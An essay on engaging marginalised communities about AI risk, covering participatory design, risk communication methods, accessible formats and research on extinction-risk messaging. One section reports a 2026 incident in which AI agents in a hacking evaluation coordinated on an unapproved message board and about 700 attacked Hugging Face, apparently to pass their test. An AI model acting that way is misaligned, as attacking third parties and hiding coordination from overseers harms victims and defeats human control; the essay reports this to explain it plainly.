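Participants in the housing study disagreed about whether the software should consider race. A staff member at a non-profit service asked how a system could be called equitable if it ignored race. A homeless African American participant thought race was not "a big deal because everybody has their battles". An official who promised to do what "the community" wanted would still have to choose between these views.

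Táíwò describes how this choice can go wrong. A journalist once offered him a story because he is Black and she is not, although he is a professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. People who gain access to influential settings often do so because they differ from the people they are supposed to represent. Deferring to them can lead to what Táíwò calls "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to applying them through deference. He prefers arrangements in which people gather information for a specific goal, as the residents and scientists did in Flint.

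Disagreement also creates a theoretical problem called the bias paradox. If all knowledge depends on social position, nobody has a neutral position from which to say that marginalised people's knowledge is better. Harding's answer was that everyone should question their own assumptions, and that an account that includes more standpoints will be less distorted. This seems to work for factual disputes, such as whether the water in Flint contained dangerous amounts of lead. It works less well for the dispute about race, which is partly about what is fair. In that case, organisers can record who held which view and why, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend, instead of reporting a majority opinion as if everyone shared it.

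### Risks that fall on everyone

Someone wrongly accused by a welfare algorithm knows a lot about that algorithm, but may learn little from this about whether a future AI system could escape human control. Standpoint theorists can accept this, since they claim an advantage only on certain subjects. Fazelpour and Fleisher think diversity helps when people test high-risk systems, for example to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. But for such tests they emphasise varied expertise, such as technical knowledge and an understanding of what malicious users can do, which people don't acquire by being poor.

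Lived experience can still be relevant to how people supervise machines. County workers told Kuo and colleagues that they saw scores they believed were wrong, but were discouraged from using the alternative assessment. Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person stepping in when something goes wrong, and these workers were worried but had little power to act. Their case is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the housing software was not resisting human control.

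The fairness argument for engaging marginalised people applies even if they have no special knowledge. Fung and Gray discuss a novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the sky. Everyone is affected, but some places benefit while others suffer worse storms. With AI, extinction would kill everyone, but people expect very different gains from developing the technology. An investor who hopes to become rich might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe that a care worker who expects to gain almost nothing would refuse. Consulting only people like the investor would make the risk look more acceptable than it is to the population as a whole. Fairness therefore gives marginalised people the same claim to be heard as everyone else, but at present they tend to have less say.

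### Coping and responsibility

Some critics worry that teaching people to cope with AI shifts responsibility from the organisations that cause harm to the people who suffer it. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), an announcement from the American research institute Data & Society, gives an example from Anuli Akanegbu's work on Black workers in Atlanta. Government and industry tell these workers to become AI-literate without saying what skills they need, which makes unemployment look like the workers' own failure rather than a shortage of good jobs. Akanegbu thinks the vagueness is intentional, which would be difficult to prove, but the workers face the same problem either way.

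Despite this objection, there is still a case for teaching people to protect themselves. A grandmother can agree a password with her family tonight in case a fraudster clones her grandson's voice, while new duties on banks or voice-cloning companies could take years. A good session could teach her to do this and explain which companies could make the fraud harder. The objection is strongest when those companies fund a session that covers only the password.

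### Does AI literacy have to come first?

Many people assume that the public must become AI-literate before it can take part in decisions about AI. For example, a worker in the county where the housing study took place thought that homeless people could comment on housing programmes but not on the software.

Kuo and colleagues tested something close to this assumption. They drew eight short comic strips, each about a different part of the system, such as its purpose, its data or how the county used it. The first panels explained a design choice, and participants used a blank panel to say what they would do. After they had answered and discussed some other people's ideas, a final panel showed what the developers had done. People without a background in AI made detailed criticisms, including that the software measured costs to hospitals and jails more than harm to homeless people.

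The participants did need information, but only about one system, and they got it during the session rather than in a course beforehand. They also depended on the researchers, who had turned long technical reports into comics and checked the comics with the county. If the comics had left out an important choice, participants might never have thought to question it.

Annand, Garasto and Groves (2026), in *Public say vs. public sway*, argue that technologists should also learn "lived experience literacy", the ability to recognise first-hand experience as expertise and act on it rather than merely collect it. They give the example of Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity that released a tool to scan Twitter posts for signs of suicidal feelings. The charity closed the tool after criticism from groups that included people who had used mental health services, and admitted that it should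 have consulted more widely. Annand and colleagues suggest teaching engineers social research methods and rewarding developers for slowing down or abandoning a system when that is the right decision. Without such changes, they argue, involving the public can become participation-washing.

The idea corrects a one-sided view of who is ignorant, but it is still a proposal, and its proponents call for research into how to build this literacy in practice. Understanding may not be enough. The county's frontline workers already understood much of what homeless people were telling them, but they lacked the authority to change the software, and the developers wouldn't explain how it calculated the scores.

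Data & Society proposes another alternative, called "AI civics". Its courses would treat AI as a part of public life in which people have rights and can act together, much as civics lessons teach how government works. Tenants or parents would learn who buys a system, who approves it and how to put pressure on them. The institute says audiences at a series of events with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025 wanted this kind of help. But people who attend evening talks about AI are probably more interested in it than most, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what people who would never attend one want.

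### A system nobody has heard of

Both proposals are hard to apply when a community has never heard of the system. Suppose a council plans to use software like the county's and asks the residents of a homeless hostel what they think of it. A survey would mostly collect first reactions. A two-hour session with comic strips would probably get much more, because the residents know why people avoid hospitals, give false details or never apply, even if they don't know what a predictive model is.

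The organisers would also strongly influence what the residents came to think. Two of the service workers Kuo and colleagues interviewed came away more worried about the software's validity or limits. They may have been right to worry, but they had also spent nearly two hours being asked to criticise it.

Developers with lived experience literacy would handle the session better. If a resident said that her friends avoid hospitals, the developers would check whether this revealed a possible fault in their data. But the residents would rely on the developers to invite them and take them seriously. If the council bought the software without telling anyone, the developers' literacy would not help the residents find out.

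AI civics could help the residents act without waiting to be invited. They could ask what software the council uses, find out when it will decide on the purchase, and turn up with a tenants' group. Data & Society hopes to work with libraries on guides to how local governments use AI. These guides might reach people before a system harms them. But they can only include what governments disclose, and someone would still have to bring them to people who don't visit libraries.

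The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, called the Algorithm Register. Its *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check explains what the software was for and gives an email address for questions. The entry lists September 2023 as the end of the software's use but leaves the start date blank.

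## Accessible explanations of AI risk

Anyone with an internet connection can look up Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, but the entry only helps people who can understand it. Experts often misjudge whether others can. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff write that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and more so when their backgrounds differ more. A researcher who writes a leaflet on AI for a homeless hostel will probably misjudge how clear it is to residents, in ways she can't notice by rereading it.

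### The mental models method

A mental model is a person's understanding of how something happens. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for writing about risks that compares experts' mental models with those of the people at risk. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) argue that an effective message concentrates on what people need to know and don't already know.

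Here is an invented example. A charity wants to write a leaflet about voice-cloning fraud for older tenants in social housing.

1. **Map expert knowledge.** The charity asks tenants what they would have to decide during such a call. It then asks bank staff and fraud investigators what affects whether the caller gets the money, and draws the answers as boxes and arrows. One arrow runs from "recordings of the grandson online" to "convincing copy of his voice".
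2. **Interview the audience.** The charity starts with open questions, such as "What do you know about scam phone calls?" It doesn't bring up cloned voices until late in the interview, because that would put the idea in people's heads.
3. **Find the gaps that matter.** Many tenants think a fake voice would sound robotic. This matters, because someone who believes it will trust a good copy. Hardly any tenants know how software copies a voice, but knowing wouldn't change what they do. Several say they couldn't ring their grandson back because they have no phone credit. The experts had missed this, so the charity adds it to the diagram.
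4. **Write.** The leaflet says that a copied voice can sound exactly like the real person, and suggests agreeing a family password, which costs nothing to use.
5. **Test.** Tenants read the draft and say whatever comes into their heads. One says she would ask the caller for his birthday instead. A fraudster could find that online, so the charity rewrites the line and tests it again.

Researchers often run a survey before writing, to find out how common each mistaken belief is.

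Projects have turned up beliefs that experts had not expected. Morgan and Fischhoff describe interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. People assumed that it contaminated a home for years, like toxic waste, when the problem is easy to fix. In Kenya, experts couldn't see why poultry farmers refused their advice to dip carcasses in disinfectant. Customers feared the chemicals and didn't want to buy the meat.

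Rating scales would probably have missed both of these beliefs. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how AI experts and the public rate AI's risks, benefits and value. Such ratings can show where the two groups disagree, but only on items the researchers thought to include.

The evidence for the mental models approach is encouraging but limited. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on 2014 searches, found over 100 papers that used the method, but only 12 that tested a finished communication. All 12 reported some benefit, usually in knowledge. Only five randomly assigned people to materials, and only four tested the materials on the specific audience they were meant for. One of those four gave residents of a Mexican town a comic book about carbon monoxide poisoning. The researchers also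 tended to write both the material and the quiz about it, which favours their own material.

One of the 12 studies tested a video about sexually transmitted diseases on young women. Those who watched it learned no more than those given a book or brochure, but they were half as likely to be diagnosed with a disease. If the charity tested its leaflet only with a quiz, it could miss an effect like this.

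Anyone applying the method to AI must decide whose knowledge goes on the expert map. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rank the risks. Of the 211 whose region it reports, 79% were from North America or Europe and two were from Africa. Such a group may know a great deal about AI models but little about how phone fraud works in Nairobi. An easy correction would be to add what local fraud investigators or market traders know.

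The method also assumes that readers have a decision to make. A grandmother can decide whether to send money, but not whether a company trains a dangerous system. The review had the same difficulty with a brochure about nuclear energy in space, and suggested that attitudes may be a better measure than behaviour for technologies that individuals can't avoid. For catastrophic AI risk, the decision might be whether to support a law. The charity would then need to map the arguments against the law as carefully as those for it.

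### Popular education

The tenants could correct the experts' map, but the charity had already chosen the subject. In popular education, the subject comes from the learners' own problems. Paulo Freire developed this approach while teaching adults to read in north-eastern Brazil in the early 1960s. His teams listened for words that mattered in a neighbourhood, such as "favela" (slum). A class would look at a picture of a favela and discuss housing, food and health before breaking the word into syllables.

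*Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) describes Freire's alternative to the banking model as a dialogue in which teachers pose problems and students reflect on their own oppression. Teachers and students then act to change the structures behind it. Freire called this combination of reflection and action "praxis". Lund and Teel explain that he saw literacy as the ability to name, question and ultimately transform social conditions, which goes far beyond the technical skill of reading.

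A session on AI risk might start at a food bank, with no mention of AI. In this invented example, eight people bring letters about money. Three of the letters say that a "review" has paused a claim, and none has a name at the bottom. When someone asks who decided this, the facilitator can explain fraud-scoring software as a possible answer. The group might then write to the benefits office to ask whether software selected their claims.

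Projects that draw on these ideas differ in how much they let participants lead. *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops, the first of which explored what residents already thought about AI. The 24 participants came from Ocean View, a low-income township in Cape Town where the apartheid government had forcibly resettled people. They wanted AI that used their local language and culture and improved their chances of earning a living, two concerns that an expert's list of AI risks might have left out.

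The workshop in *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) draws on critical pedagogy but includes a 10-minute talk on AI hype and algorithmic bias. Freire might have called this a "deposit", his term for knowledge handed to passive students. But the talk is short, and participants are also asked whether it is necessary to use AI in the given context at all, which could undermine the workshop's whole agenda.

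Exercises that let people work with an AI system's data can get them to question the system. Autuori, in *Decoding Bias in Generative AI*, plans workshops in which people relabel images, rearrange datasets and make small homemade magazines. Relabelling is a promising exercise because people can see what is wrong with some labels without knowing any statistics. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training image software, included pictures of real people labelled "loser" and "kleptomaniac". Autuori's project has not yet reported results.

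Starting from people's own problems works less well for systems they have never heard of. Few people know that AI can assess eligibility for benefits, so the food bank group might have spent the session discussing rude staff. The facilitator would then have had to choose between letting the group continue and steering it towards software.

Participants are unlikely to raise catastrophic risk themselves. A facilitator could connect it to something they know, such as being unable to find anyone at a benefits office with the authority to correct a computer's mistake. This comparison is reasonable as long as the facilitator explains that the office could still overrule its software, whereas people who had lost control of an AI system could not.

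### Counts instead of percentages

Most explanations of risk eventually need a number. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people's faces for matches to a police watchlist. Group A makes up 40,000 of those people, and the camera wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of them. Group B makes up the other 10,000, and the camera wrongly flags 1 in 500. Each group therefore gets 20 false alerts.

A police force could truthfully say that the camera makes the same number of mistakes with both groups. It could also say that the camera correctly ignores 99.95% of group A and 99.8% of group B, which makes the gap look tiny. The clearest version uses the same base for both groups:

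- Out of every 10,000 people in group A, the camera wrongly flags 5.
- Out of every 10,000 people in group B, it wrongly flags 20.

If police stop everyone the camera flags, a member of group B is four times as likely to be stopped wrongly. That ratio sounds alarming on its own, so it helps to add that 9,980 of every 10,000 people in group B walk past without a false alert.

Counts also help people work out what an alert means. Suppose ten more people in the crowd are on the watchlist, and the camera flags eight of them. It has then flagged 48 people, 40 of them wrongly, so five out of six alerts are mistakes. This surprises people who have just heard that the camera is right more than 99% of the time.

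Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students were given the same kind of problem and had to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. They got 7% of answers right when the problem used probabilities and 45% when it used counts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant, and that 87% could after they learned to translate probabilities into counts. The second result reflects training as well as format, and neither group resembles people at a food bank.

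Counts do not always help, and vague questions may be one reason. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* tested an internet security problem and found that about 15% of people answered the hardest question correctly with either format. The question asked only "what is the likelihood", so some people replied "very likely", which the researchers marked wrong.

*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a large review of health research, found strong evidence that people calculate differences between risks more easily from figures such as "5 per 1,000" than from percentages or "1 in X". The camera's "1 in 2,000" and "1 in 500" are therefore a poor choice for a leaflet, because the bigger number belongs to the smaller risk. Pighin (2023) notes that the "1 in X" format can also change what people intend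 to do about a risk. A second large review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found that calculating is easier when the denominators match.

Results are mixed on whether counts or percentages are easier to read off a page, so *Beyond Fracture Probability* overstates the case when it says counts are "consistently easier" to understand. Ancker and colleagues describe a large study in which people located figures in a table more accurately when the figures were given as percentages. They also report that people remember whole numbers better than decimals, which is a reason to avoid "0.05%".

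Pictures can help too. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers makes differences easier to calculate. *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends rows of small figures with some coloured in, and reports that they improve understanding even among people who struggle with numbers. Ancker and colleagues found that people remember human figures better than blocks. A leaflet has no room for 10,000 figures, but it could show the 48 people the camera flagged and colour in the eight who were on the watchlist. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found too little research to recommend animation, so it may not be worth the money.

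Counts such as "10 in 100" don't work for catastrophic risk. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't say which people the figure refers to. It recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes." An expert's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction from AI can't be reworded this way, because there is no group of civilisations that have built advanced AI in which to count extinctions. The figure measures how strongly the expert believes extinction will happen. A drawing of 100 planets with ten crossed out would make it look like a count. It is more honest to say who holds the view, how far other experts disagree, and why.

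### Rewriting an incident in plain language

Incidents can be easier to explain than probabilities because they have already happened. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a technical report the following month, alongside a separate review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

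The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while trying to get past a hacking evaluation, and that roughly 700 directly attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

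A plain version for a community leaflet might read:

> In July 2026, AI programs run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had been testing how well the programs could hack. Nobody had told the programs to attack the other company. About 1,200 programs swapped messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen a warning sign in June. They looked into it and let the test carry on.

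Each change makes the story easier to follow but also alters it:

| Technical wording | Plain wording | What readers gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents | AI programs | They don't picture spies or estate agents | The idea that these programs can take many steps without a person |
| Cybersecurity evaluation | Testing how well the programs could hack | They can see why the programs were hacking at all | The fact that such tests are a normal safety check |
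| Unsanctioned message board | A board that OpenAI had not approved | A familiar picture | The scale, since the leaflet leaves out the 70,000 messages and files |
| Accessed third-party environments | Broke into another company's computers | A clear idea of the harm | The other victims, including a customer of the company Modal Labs |
| Staff determined the evaluation did not need to stop | Staff let the test carry on | They notice that people made a choice | A sense of how little the staff may have known in June |

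The last change is probably the most important. The technical wording makes a human decision sound like a reading from an instrument. The plain wording could instead be unfair to the staff, because readers know how the story ended and the staff didn't. Keeping "They looked into it" adds four words but makes the plain wording fairer.

Some plain words are worse than the jargon. "Secretly" is shorter than "on a board that OpenAI had not approved", but it implies an intention to deceive. "The programs wanted to cheat" is vivid, but readers may imagine a human-like desire. "Escaped" suggests that the programs left their computers and are still at large. "Seven hundred AIs" could suggest 700 different inventions, although a company can run many copies of one model at once.

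The leaflet also doesn't explain why the programs attacked. A writer could add that they seem to have been looking for a way to pass the test. The extra sentence is probably worth including because it would help readers understand one of the main arguments about catastrophic risk, which is that a program can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, even if nobody designed it to be hostile.

### Three sets of materials

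*A People's Guide to AI* (2018), by Mimi Onuoha and Diana Nucera (also known as Mother Cyborg), is an early workbook on AI for people outside the technology industry. Allied Media Projects in Detroit published it. It takes a popular education approach and asks readers to think about what kind of future they want. It came out four years before ChatGPT, so a teacher using it now would have to add material on chatbots, convincing deepfakes and AI agents.

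*We Are AI* is a free course with a comic book for each of its five modules. New York University developed it with an open-education charity and the Queens Public Library, refining the materials over several pilots with librarians and library users (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025). Small groups work through the course together, and the facilitator doesn't need to be an expert. The comics are available in English, Spanish and Ukrainian.

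The course first explains an algorithm as a recipe for baking bread. Participants then write their own recipes for chicken noodle soup and argue about which is best. No recipe wins, because a parent, a chef and a café owner want different things from a soup. This shows, without mathematics, that people choose what a system should aim for. Later modules apply the idea to a fictional company's hiring software and to a tool that scores families for the risk of child abuse.

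Participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another, but nobody tested what they knew. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. Not all of the 41 participants completed the surveys. They were all librarians or other university staff, so the results give little evidence of how the course would work for someone who left school at 14.

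Vandermaesen's *Amai! Inclusive AI Education for the Digitally Vulnerable* describes how the Flemish project amai! developed lessons on deepfakes for adults who have difficulty reading. The project began with focus groups of teachers from LIGO, which provides basic adult education in Flanders. The teachers wanted lessons on privacy and online safety, but also turned out to need help understanding AI themselves, so the project added them to its audience.

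The team sat in on classes in Antwerp and tested drafts at several LIGO centres, and found that it had overestimated the learners' digital skills. The final lesson starts with a deepfake of the teacher, made with the teacher's consent, instead of a definition. Learners type things for it to say, some of them slightly controversial. The exercise requires very little reading, and learners are likely to remember it because they see their own teacher say what they typed.

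By the time Vandermaesen wrote, the project had reached over 100 educators and volunteers, but he reports no test of what learners understood. Because the learners know their teacher and know that the video is fake, they may leave thinking that deepfakes are easy to spot. A second exercise with unfamiliar clips, some real and some fake, would show whether they had become better at telling the difference or just more confident.

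Of these projects, amai! seems to have learned the most from its audience before finishing its materials, while *We Are AI* has the most evidence about what happened after its materials were finished. An organiser could do both by developing materials in the classroom, as amai! did, and then testing what people learned from them.

### Easy Read, signing, translation, audio and print

Easy Read is a format for people with learning disabilities. It uses large type and short sentences, each with a picture beside it, and good producers ask people with learning disabilities to check the drafts. The camera example might become: "The camera looks for people the police want to find. Sometimes it picks the wrong person. This happens more to people in group B." This version keeps the point about unfairness but leaves out the size of the gap. A row of figures could show the gap, if test readers understood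 it. The text could also suit people who are tired, stressed or new to English, although childish-looking pictures may put them off.

Subtitles don't make a video accessible to every deaf person. British Sign Language has its own grammar, and written English is a second language for many people who grew up signing. Terms such as "machine learning" may have no settled sign, so an interpreter who hasn't seen the script in advance has to spell them letter by letter or improvise. Deaf people who know the subject can agree on signs with the interpreter beforehand.

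Translation can introduce mistakes. In Spanish, "agente" is an everyday word for a police officer, so a literal translation of the Hugging Face story would read as 700 police officers attacking a company. Asking a second translator to put the text back into English can catch some errors, but it might miss this one because "agentes" would come back as "agents". A Spanish speaker who knows nothing about AI would notice it straight away.

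Audio reaches people who don't read, and it can use local voices and dialect. In Ocean View, the youth organisation that worked with Oluwatuyi and colleagues was also developing a digital radio station that residents could receive over a community wireless network. Listeners can't go back to a figure they missed, so a radio version of the camera example should probably keep only one comparison (5 and 20 out of every 10,000).

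Print still matters for people with no internet connection, who can't read important details placed behind a QR code. A grandmother can keep a card about cloned voices next to her phone, where she will need it. But AI changes quickly, and printed advice goes out of date. Advice to "listen for a robotic voice" could now do harm, while "ring back on the number you already have" will probably stay useful for longer.

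### When analogies and pictures mislead

The soup recipe illustrates well that people choose a system's goals, but it is a poor analogy for how modern AI works. A cook writes down the steps, and anyone can read them and find the one that spoiled the soup. Developers train a chatbot on vast amounts of text instead of writing its steps, and even they can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer. *We Are AI* moves on to learning from data in its second module, but someone who attended only the first might think that fixing a biased system means finding the faulty step.

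A common alternative is to compare a chatbot to the predictive text on a phone. This explains why a chatbot can produce a fluent sentence that is false, but it makes AI sound feeble and leaves out that systems built on the same technology can carry out long tasks or break into a company's computers. Comparing AI to a child is misleading because it suggests that the system will grow up, acquire ordinary human feelings and settle down.

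Facilitators can deal with this by asking people where an analogy stops working. Discussing a question such as "How is a chatbot not like predictive text?" takes a couple of minutes and often reveals what people think AI is. Using two analogies with different faults may also help, although it takes longer and could confuse people who want a simple answer.

Pictures have the same problem, and readers are less likely to question them. News stories about AI often show a white humanoid robot. Someone whose benefits stopped because of a risk score is unlikely to recognise her experience in that picture. A picture of a letter from the benefits office, or of a phone showing a grandson's name, would be closer to what people experience.

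The robot image is also misleading about catastrophic risk because it suggests that AI would need a body to be dangerous. People can then dismiss the danger by pointing out that robots are still clumsy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies. A photograph of a data centre would be more accurate but dull, and readers might conclude that someone could simply pull the plug. The caption could say whether that is true in the case described.

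### Whether warnings help people decide

Most chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either this line alone or a set of cards, each explaining one risk of AI with an example. In one example, a user asks how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about them.

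The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks reduced it more than general ones. Explaining why the risks arise had no clear effect. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The cards affected people differently in ways that the averages don't show and that matter for marginalised groups. Among people who knew more about AI, those who saw the cards were more confident in their decisions than those who saw only the standard line. Among people who knew less, the cards reduced trust by more but did not change confidence. People who said they don't enjoy analytical thinking felt less confident after seeing the cards. A warning on its own may therefore make the people who most need help more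 wary without helping them decide.

The experiment is limited as evidence about such people. The participants came from an online panel, and 55% had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers measured AI knowledge with two quiz questions. They asked how confident people felt but did not check whether they made better decisions. Lower trust could help someone who relied on a chatbot too much, but harm someone who can't afford a doctor and was using it sensibly.

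Zhou and colleagues cite an older analysis of 127 papers on health warnings, which found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people what they can do. Each card about a health chatbot might therefore include a question that is safe to ask it, a question to take to a pharmacist instead, and the number of a free helpline.

A community group can test a draft by asking five or six of the intended readers to explain it in their own words, since it usually can't run an experiment with 500 people. With the Hugging Face leaflet, the group could ask whether anyone had a chance to stop the attack, because a reader who says no has missed the part about the warning in June.

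## Which risks to raise, and where teaching becomes campaigning

A clear leaflet can still cover the wrong risks. An organiser with two hours at a food bank has to decide how much time, if any, to spend on human extinction when some of the people in the room have had their benefits stopped. Some critics would say none, because they think talk of extinction distracts from harm already happening.

### The distraction claim

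A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument rests on four claims: the public, the press and governments have limited attention; talk of extinction uses up some of it; that attention would otherwise go to present harms rather than to something unrelated to AI; and present harms deserve it more.

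Raising extinction risk doesn't necessarily draw attention away from present harms, even though attention is limited. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month about AI risks, two on extinction and eight on present harms, and then adds four on extinction. If it still runs only ten, just four can cover present harms. But if the extinction stories make readers more curious about AI in general, the editor might run 16, with ten on present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the second outcome is more typical. Extinction's share of the coverage grows in both cases, so a critic who measures shares would conclude that it distracts from present harms even when readers learn more about them than before.

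Whether present harms deserve more attention than a possible catastrophe depends partly on how likely people think the catastrophe is, and partly on how they weigh a speculative disaster against a certain injury. Some rules would help with both. For example, independent testing before release could catch a biased screening tool or a model that helps people make weapons. But a limit on training the most powerful systems would do nothing for a tenant like Mary Louis, who was refused a flat because of a simple score.

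Critics also ask who benefits. An article in The Wire Science argues that AI's builders give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they already cause. A piece in Scientific American complains that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or academics with industry funding. These are good reasons to check what companies say, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it has a selfish motive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries call extinction the most important risk. It doesn't dismiss that risk, and it also finds the usual list of immediate harms inadequate for the global South.

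### Testing the claim on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms, which is one part of this argument. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

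The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

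The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. The third experiment found a smaller rise of 0.12, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

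One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this fell just short of significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The three experiments had 69 registered hypotheses, and about three of those would look significant by chance at the usual threshold if no effects were real. When impact was measured again in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.11, well within chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true drop of 0.1 is still possible there, but a drop of 0.42 is not very plausible.

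Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false, which goes too far. The experiments measured opinions immediately after participants saw five headlines once, so they can't show what years of coverage do, how a foundation divides a fixed budget, or which bills a parliament finds time for. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants were also users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, which means few of them can have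 lacked internet access.

The findings suggest that mentioning extinction at the food bank won't make people care less about their benefits. But the session is only two hours long, so spending 40 minutes on extinction would leave 80 for everything else.

### Which messages people choose

Talking about extinction may not motivate people to act, which gives campaigners a different reason to avoid it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 American adults in October 2025 about which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

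The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which makes people choose between items because they tend to rate everything as important when they can. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

In this invented example, ten people each see the same four messages once. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people choose it as most compelling minus the number of times they choose it as least compelling, all divided by the number of times they see it.

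| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 6 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |

The scores add up to zero, so some message must score below the others. Extinction would score −0.6 whether all ten people were ready to sign a petition about it or none of them would sign a petition about anything. MaxDiff is a good way to choose between messages, but it doesn't measure whether any of them works.

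In the real survey, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. All three messages about children did well. The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the score of the mental health theme, so a theme's result can depend heavily on the wording of its three sentences.

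The survey did not measure whether people took action, and the focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would prompt much of it. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers also weighted the sample by sex, age, region, education and vote but not by income or ethnicity, so the ranking may not hold for marginalised groups. Inequality, for example, scored poorly overall but did best among people aged 25 to 34, and might do better still among people who live with its effects.

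The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. That aim explains why they asked what moves people rather than what people need to know, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. Their strategy is to use worries about jobs and children to build support for measures such as safety testing and independent audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children might be happy to help reduce those risks too, or might feel used on finding out later.

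### Polls since September 2026

This ranking dates from before warnings about rogue AI agents set off a wider debate in the United States in September 2026. Concern about extinction was already common, but few people treated it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two.

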